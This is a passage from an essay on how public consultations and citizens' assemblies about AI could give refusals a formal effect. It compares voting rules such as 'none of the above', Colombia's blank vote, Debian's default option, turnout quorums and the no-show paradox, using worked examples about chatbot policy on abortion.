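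The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, and the change was statistically significant. The remit alone does not easily explain these changes, because members were still free to report distrust of AI on a questionnaire.

But the questionnaires can't show what changed people's minds. Members may have responded to good evidence, to mostly favourable speakers, or to several pleasant weekends with the organisers. Nobody surveyed a similar group that did not attend. The average employment score of 1.5 is also strange, because it means that members almost completely rejected the idea that AI threatens employment, while their own report warns of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. GM Nation's groups, who looked for much of their information themselves, became less accepting of the technology, so learning about a technology does not reliably make people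 accept it.

Critics can argue instead that members recommended conditions because they weren't allowed to recommend anything else. Petit and Oleart make a good case for this in the Belgian panel, and the Brussels jury on electricity worked under a similar restriction. The main evidence against it as a general explanation is the Australian jury on AI in health care, which chose conditions even though its question allowed a refusal. South Australia's nuclear jury, which was asked a question with almost the same wording, shows that members do refuse when they want to. However, nuclear waste storage was a single project that did not yet exist, so members could stop it by saying no, whereas saying no to AI in health care would not remove the software already in hospitals.

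I find the Australian result more persuasive than the Belgian scores, but only 28 people completed the process, and more than 98% of invited households had not volunteered for it. Opponents of the technology may never have joined, in which case the jury could not have changed their minds or silenced them.

An experiment could separate these explanations:

1. Ask everyone who receives an invitation whether anybody should use the system at all, including people who decline to take part.
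2. Divide the volunteers at random between juries that consider whether to use it and juries that consider only how. Give them the same witnesses.
3. Repeat the original question in a secret ballot at the end and again six months later, and put it to a similar group that attended nothing.

If information changes minds, opposition should fall in both kinds of jury but not in the group that stayed at home. If refusals go unseen because of the remit, opposition should persist in the secret ballots of both kinds of jury, but appear in the recommendations only where jurors could discuss whether to use the system. If opponents decline to take part, the organiser will see this in the replies to the invitation before anyone meets. The organiser would need several juries of each kind, because a fall in opposition from 20% to 10% in a jury of 30 is only three people.

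Assemblies proposed in 2026 could include at least the first step. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI. Its task would be to consider how the country should "deal with this transformation", which takes the transformation for granted. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a call for a permanent assembly in Scotland. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of AI laboratories and national governments, that could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. This proposal comes closest to the subject of the petitions. People who want development to stop would have a reason to attend, provided that the assembly could choose to stop it.

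## Voting rules that let a refusal change the result

An assembly with the power to stop an AI system would need a rule for how many refusals are enough to stop it. AI consultations have rarely needed such a rule, because refusing usually has no formal effect on their results. Elections, referendums and volunteer organisations have tried several rules that give refusals a formal effect.

### "None of the above"

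In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered the Election Commission to add a "none of the above" button, or NOTA, to voting machines. The judges hoped this would lead parties to choose more honest candidates. But if NOTA comes first, the candidate with the next most votes still takes the seat. In one village election in Maharashtra, NOTA got 627 of 849 votes and the winner got 120. Nevada has a similar option. In a 1976 Republican primary there, "None of These Candidates" got 16,097 votes, and Walden Earhart won the nomination with 9,831.

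According to Vision IAS's *Supreme Court questions the effectiveness of the NOTA (None of the above)* (2026), a summary by an exam-coaching company, the court noted in February 2026 that NOTA had done little to change whom parties nominate. This is unsurprising, because a candidate can finish behind NOTA and still win.

Indian voters cannot choose "none of the above" (NOTA) if only one candidate stands, because no poll takes place. Jain (2025) reports in *Can Voters Be Denied NOTA Option In Elections With Only One Candidate?* that judges asked whether the "invisible will" of voters who reject a sole candidate should be defeated. According to Khandelwal's *Supreme Court vs Centre*, a government lawyer asked in return what would happen if NOTA beat the sole candidate and then won the rerun too.

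Under Colombia's constitution, if blank votes win a majority in an election for mayor, for example, the authorities must repeat the election, but only once. The Constitutional Court confirmed in *Sentencia SU221/15* (2015) that a majority means half plus one of the valid votes, so blank votes don't force a rerun just by outnumbering each candidate's votes.

The town of Bello had such a rerun in 2011. Party alliances had left voters with a single candidate for mayor, Germán Londoño of the Conservative Party. The official figures in *Resolución Número 12715 de 2011* (2011) show that 60,931 of the 107,511 valid votes, or 57%, were blank. MOE (2011), a Colombian election-monitoring group, explained that Londoño could not stand again but that his party could back someone else. Colombia Reports' *Colombian town repeats elections after ‘none of the above’ vote* (2011) lists the party's new candidate,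 Carlos Muñoz, among five. Muñoz became mayor, so the blank vote gave the town a choice of candidates but did not keep the Conservative Party out of office.

The blank vote rarely wins. Palacio (2020) counts 14 wins up to 2012, three in mayoral elections and 11 in local board elections, and three more by 2019. Zol FM (2026) reported that the blank vote received only 1.72% in the first round of the 2026 presidential election, though that was more than six of the 11 candidates received. Presumably, dissatisfied voters could find someone to support among 11 candidates, while those in Bello could not.

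Someone who has to rank four similar chatbot answers is closer to the voters in Bello. If a majority rejected all four, a rule like Colombia's would require the organiser to offer different ones. The organiser would also need to define "different", or a developer could bring back a rejected answer with a few words changed.

### A default option that proposals must beat

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, gives refusal a permanent place on its ballots. Its members rank the proposals along with a default option, which is now "none of the above". The constitution of Debian sets out how to count the votes:

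1. Drop every proposal that too few voters rank above the default.
2. Drop every proposal that does not beat the default by the required majority, which is usually a simple one.
3. Compare the remaining options in pairs. An option that beats all the others wins. If the results form a circle, ignore the weakest defeats until there is a winner.

A note in the constitution says that voters consider unacceptable any option they rank below the default. Someone like Edith, who wants chatbots to stay off the subject of abortion, could therefore reject every proposal by ranking them all below the default, and still show which ones they consider worse.

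In August 2026 the Debian project voted on whether its contributors may use large language models. Its *General Resolution* (2026) reports the results for eight proposals.

| Proposal | Ranked above "none of the above" | Ranked below it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI-assisted contributions in the founding document | 144 | 257 |
| Reject language models as far as practical | 176 | 230 |
| Allow AI as an aid but not its output as a contribution | 213 | 192 |
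| Avoid language models because of climate damage | 225 | 176 |
| Allow responsible use and encourage disclosure | 281 | 126 |

The last proposal won. It beat each of the others in a direct comparison, so it would also have won without the default option. Including the default option showed that 126 of the 407 people who ranked it and the winner differently, or 31%, found the winning policy unacceptable. It also showed that a narrow majority would have accepted a rule keeping AI output out of contributions, although that proposal lost to the winner by 251 votes to 139. Neither fact would have been visible if people had voted only for a single favourite.

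The default option sometimes wins. In Debian's *General Resolution* on declassifying parts of a private mailing list, "further discussion", then the default, beat the proposal by 134 votes to 118. That option suited people who wanted a better proposal more than people who wanted to drop the subject. Debian's *General Resolution* on changing the voting process later proposed making "none of the above" the default instead.

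Members can also put a refusal on the ballot as a proposal of its own. In 2021 they voted on whether to comment on Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation. Roeckx (2021), the project's secretary, announced that the winning option was "Debian will not issue a public statement on this issue". This result settled the matter, whereas a win for the default option would have left it undecided. An AI consultation could offer Dev, who objects to the company polling the public, a similar option, such as "This company should not decide this question."

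### Turnout quorums

Italians can repeal a law by referendum, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate takes part. In April 1999, 91% of valid votes favoured changing the electoral law, but turnout was 49.6%, so the law stayed. In June 2025, five referendums on employment and citizenship failed with turnout of about 30%, after governing parties encouraged people not to vote.

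Under a turnout quorum, an opponent who votes "no" can help the proposal by raising turnout. The 1999 proposal would have passed if another half a per cent of the electorate had voted against it. Abstention counts against a proposal whatever the reason for it, so people who are ill, busy or indifferent help to defeat it just as much as those who stay at home on purpose.

Debian's quorum counts supporters instead of all voters. In 2026 a proposal needed at least 49 of the project's 1,045 developers to rank it above the default option. An opponent can't help a proposal reach this number by voting against it.

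But this kind of quorum can also make an option lose because someone voted for it. In an example from Voss's *Quorum in the Debian Voting System*, option B is about to win when one more person votes, ranking B first. That ballot also gives a fourth option, which has no chance of winning, the last supporter it needs to meet its quorum. The fourth option re-enters the count, which changes the tie-break, and A wins. Voss warns that dropping an option can easily change the result like this, even in a large vote, whenever the default option is part of a circle of defeats.

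### Standing aside and blocking

Groups that decide by consensus often distinguish standing aside from blocking. A member who stands aside disagrees but lets the proposal go ahead, usually without having to help carry it out, while a member who blocks stops the proposal.

The European Union requires unanimity for most foreign policy decisions, so a single government can block one. A government can also abstain and make a formal declaration, in which case it doesn't have to apply the decision but accepts that it commits the EU. Austria, Ireland and Malta did this in February 2022 when the EU agreed to pay for weapons for Ukraine, and the payments went ahead. From 2023 Hungary blocked further money from the same fund, and the other governments had to look for ways around its veto.

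Abstentions with a declaration block a decision only if the governments making them are at least a third of the members and represent at least a third of the EU's population. An organiser could adopt a similar rule for passes, on the grounds that a third of participants passing on a proposal is a good reason not to proceed with it.

Standing aside works only for people who can opt out of the result. It might suit Amina, who could switch off a chatbot's opinions, but not Edith, who worries about what chatbots do to other people, or a patient whose only hospital uses an AI system to decide whom to treat first.

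### When staying at home works better than voting

Even when a vote has no quorum rule, some voters can get a better result by not voting. Fishburn and Brams discovered this in a common form of ranked voting and called it the no-show paradox. Suppose 100 people rank three rules for what a chatbot should do when someone asks about abortion: give its view, set out the arguments, or stay silent.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
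|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | View | Arguments | Silence |
| 28 | Arguments | View | Silence |
| 31 | Silence | Arguments | View |

The organiser eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and moves each of its votes to that voter's next choice. "Arguments" is eliminated with 28 votes, and "view" then beats "silence" by 69 to 31. Edith and the 30 others who prefer silence get the rule they like least.

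If four of the 31 stay at home, "silence" has only 27 votes and is eliminated first. Its votes move to "arguments", which beats "view" by 55 to 41. By not voting, the four get their second choice instead of their last.

Comparing the options in pairs would have avoided this, because "arguments" beats "view" by 59 to 41 and "silence" by 69 to 31. An option that beats every other in this way is a Condorcet winner. Many theorists think a voting rule should always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. But in 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that every such rule sometimes produces the no-show paradox if there are at least four options and 25 voters.

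In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) used a computer to lower to 12 the number of voters at which the paradox becomes unavoidable for rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. They also found such a rule that avoids the paradox with four options and up to 11 voters, so the number can't be lowered further. A small committee can therefore use a rule of this kind and avoid the paradox, but a public consultation with four or more options can't.

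Brandt and colleagues give a simpler proof that shows how the paradox arises under maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. They construct six ballots ranking options a, b, c and d, then consider what happens when a seventh voter joins.

- If a or b was winning, add someone who ranks the options a, b, c, d. The winner becomes c, which this person likes less than either a or b.
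- If c or d was winning, add someone who ranks them d, c, b, a. The winner becomes b, which this person likes less than either c or d.

Whichever option wins with six voters, a seventh could join and get a result they like less than if they had stayed home. With only three options, maximin avoids this paradox if it breaks ties in a fixed order, according to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024). A simple majority vote between two options also avoids it if there is no turnout quorum.

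Few people know enough about how others will vote to exploit the paradox. It is more of a problem for an organiser who tells reluctant participants that they have nothing to lose by taking part, because many common voting rules can't guarantee that.

Bachmann and colleagues argue that AI systems which take people's preferences into account should ensure, as far as possible, that nobody ends up less satisfied for having stated theirs. They worry that a system might use what people say to pursue its main objective at those people's expense. They propose running a system on many requests, with and without each person's stated preferences, and counting how often the person is at least as satisfied when the system has those preferences. This test is useful, but a system that ignores everyone would get a perfect score because its results would be the same either way. Developers would therefore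 also have to check that people's input makes a difference.

### One set of answers under different rules

Suppose an organiser asks 100 new people about a compromise in which a chatbot would set out the arguments on abortion, then give its own view if the user still wants it. The participants fall into two opinion groups. Eight people in the smaller group ignore the buttons and write that AI should not be used for this at all.

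| Group | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Refuse any use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Both | 57 | 21 | 14 | 8 | 100 |

The next table applies several rules to these answers. Each group-aware score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates, without the small correction that Polis adds. The cut-off is 0.723, the value Huang and colleagues used. A refusal threshold stops a proposal if a given share of participants refuse any use of AI for the purpose.

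| Rule | Figure | Result | What the result loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of those who agree or disagree | 57 of 78, or 73% | Passes | Passes and refusals |
| The same, with refusals counted as disagreement | 57 of 86, or 66.3% | Fails by one vote | Passes, and how refusal differs from dissent |
| Two-thirds of everyone | 57 of 100 | Fails | How passes, dissent and refusals differ |
| Group-aware consensus, everyone counted | 0.225 | Fails | How passes, dissent and refusals differ |
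| The same, with refusals removed as off-topic | 0.28 | Fails | Refusals, and how passes differ from dissent |
| The same, with passes removed too | 0.39 | Fails | Refusals and passes |
| Proportional slate of 5 statements | A group needs 20 people | No verdict | Refusals, which have no guaranteed place |
| Proportional slate of 13 statements | A group needs 8 people | No verdict | Passes, which express no shared view |
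| Refusal threshold of 5% | 8% refuse | Blocked | The size of the majority, and all dissent |
| Refusal threshold of 10% | 8% refuse | Not blocked | Refusals, unless the next vote counts them |

The first three rows use the same two-thirds requirement, but whether the proposal passes depends on whom the organiser includes in the total. An organiser who chooses the total after seeing the votes can choose the result. The same is true of the refusal threshold, since 5% and 10% both sound reasonable, and an organiser who already knows that the figure is 8% can choose the result by picking one or the other.

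Under the first rule, the eight people who refused would have done better to hide their real view and press disagree, because the proposal would then have failed by one vote. They wrote what they thought instead, so the organiser left them out and the proposal passed. A rule that counts refusals as disagreement removes this disadvantage, but the organiser should still report refusals and disagreements separately.

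Deleting the eight comments as off-topic raises the group-aware score by a quarter. The result doesn't change here, because all three scores are far below the cut-off of 0.723. But with a cut-off of 0.25, the moderator who deleted the comments would have decided the outcome. A moderator who has to delete refusals from the list of statements could still count the people who wrote them in the total.

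The slates only show which views the public holds, so they don't produce a verdict. The eight people are guaranteed a place on the longer slate only if they all approve a statement that expresses their view.

No single number can preserve all four kinds of answer, so the organiser can publish the first table next to whichever result it uses. It also needs to choose the rule, the total and any threshold before voting starts.

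### Hold-outs, the status quo and strategy

People who object to giving refusals this much force often worry about hold-outs, who withhold their consent to get something in return. From 1652, a single deputy in the Polish parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to use this veto, and Poland abolished it in 1791.

A threshold gives each person far less bargaining power than a veto does. If everyone had to consent to the chatbot proposal, the developer would need to win over all eight people who refused, and the last of them could ask for almost anything. With a 5% threshold, it would need only four of the eight, so it could turn to someone else if one person asked for too much. People who answer an anonymous survey can't easily bargain anyway, although a campaign group could bargain for them.

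Some bargaining is also good. If patients refuse to accept a hospital's AI system until the hospital fixes a fault that harmed them, they are holding out, but the hospital should probably fix it. The number of people who refuse doesn't show whether their demand is reasonable, so the organiser has to collect their reasons as well.

A second objection is that refusal protects the status quo. It often does, but the people who refuse may not want the status quo. When Debian voted on language models, some contributors were already using them and the project had no rule against it. A victory for "none of the above" would have left that unchanged, so opponents of AI could get a ban only by winning a vote for one. Changing the founding document would have required three times as many votes for as against.

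Edith would have the same problem if a chatbot already discussed abortion. Blocking a new rule would leave the old one in place, which she might like even less. So the organiser has to say what happens after a refusal. For a new use of AI, the natural default is not to deploy it. For a system already in use, the organiser could adopt a temporary rule with an end date, so that neither side gains by delaying forever.

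The third objection is that people will refuse strategically. Hertzog (2006), in *About the “condorcet” votes*, complained about a Debian ballot that ranked "further discussion" just below the voter's favourite, which he took to mean "My option or none". Voss gives an example of how well this tactic can work.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | B | A | Default |
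| 10 | A | Default | B |

B beats both A and the default by 15 to 10. But if a proposal needs 20 people to rank it above the default, Debian's rules drop B because only 15 did so, and A wins. If the other ten had ranked B second, all 25 would have ranked it above the default, and B would have won. Voss considers it a defect that an option can lose even though a majority prefers it to each of the others.

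A refusal threshold creates a similar temptation. With a threshold of 10%, the eight people who refused the chatbot proposal couldn't block it. But if two of the 21 who merely disagreed pretended to oppose any use of AI, the total would reach ten, enough to block it. In a consultation open to everyone, a campaign could quickly recruit two more people to refuse.

Choosing participants by lottery makes it harder to recruit enough refusers to reach a threshold, but a sample can still reach it by chance. If 4% of the public would refuse, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of reaching a 5% threshold. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 7%.

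A limited power of refusal largely answers all three objections. Colombia's blank vote can force only one rerun, and the British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them. In an AI consultation, refusals above the threshold could oblige the organiser to reconsider the proposal, respond publicly to the reasons for refusing, and hold a second, final vote. A hold-out would gain only a delay, and people would have less reason to pretend to refuse.

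This would also give Edith much less than a veto. That seems fair for a chatbot rule that the developer can change next month. But it would be too weak for a system that nobody could withdraw once it was in use, where the case for letting a fairly small minority block the decision is much stronger.

### Setting conditions before anyone builds the system

Voters can also set conditions for accepting a system. Bachmann and colleagues suggest this for the first decision about any AI system, which is whether to authorise it for a given use. Besides voting yes or no, people could name minimum requirements, such as a limit on bias in software that filters job applications. The public would choose the measures and binding thresholds before development starts, and the finished system would have to meet those thresholds before anyone could use it. A system approved for one purpose would need a new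 decision for another.

They recommend combining different thresholds with rules based on the median, the middle answer, because extreme or strategic answers affect it less than they affect an average. Suppose 100 people name the highest error rate they would accept in a hospital's AI system. Forty-four say 2%, 48 say 5%, and eight say 0% because they want no such system. The median is 2%, but it rises to 5% if the organiser leaves out the eight. Opponents can therefore make the conditions stricter even if they lose the decision on whether to build the system.

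But if someone who would refuse even a perfect system answers 0%, they look like someone with very high standards. An organiser could avoid this by adding the answer "no error rate would make this acceptable" and reporting how many people chose it. It could still count those people as 0% when calculating the median, as long as it tells them beforehand. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method for choosing the measures and thresholds together, so an organiser would probably have to choose the measures first.

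Another approach lets the AI system itself decline. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that developers' training datasets leave out examples that people disagree on, which teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. They want a model to recognise such cases and respond differently, for example by presenting several positions, asking for more information or passing the decision to people who are accountable for it. In a small test with 91 prompts, four models did this properly in only 13.7% of their responses.

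An organiser could mark the questions on which many participants disagreed, passed or refused, instead of deleting those questions. A model trained to use these marks might then set out the arguments on abortion without giving its own opinion, which would satisfy Amina but not Edith.
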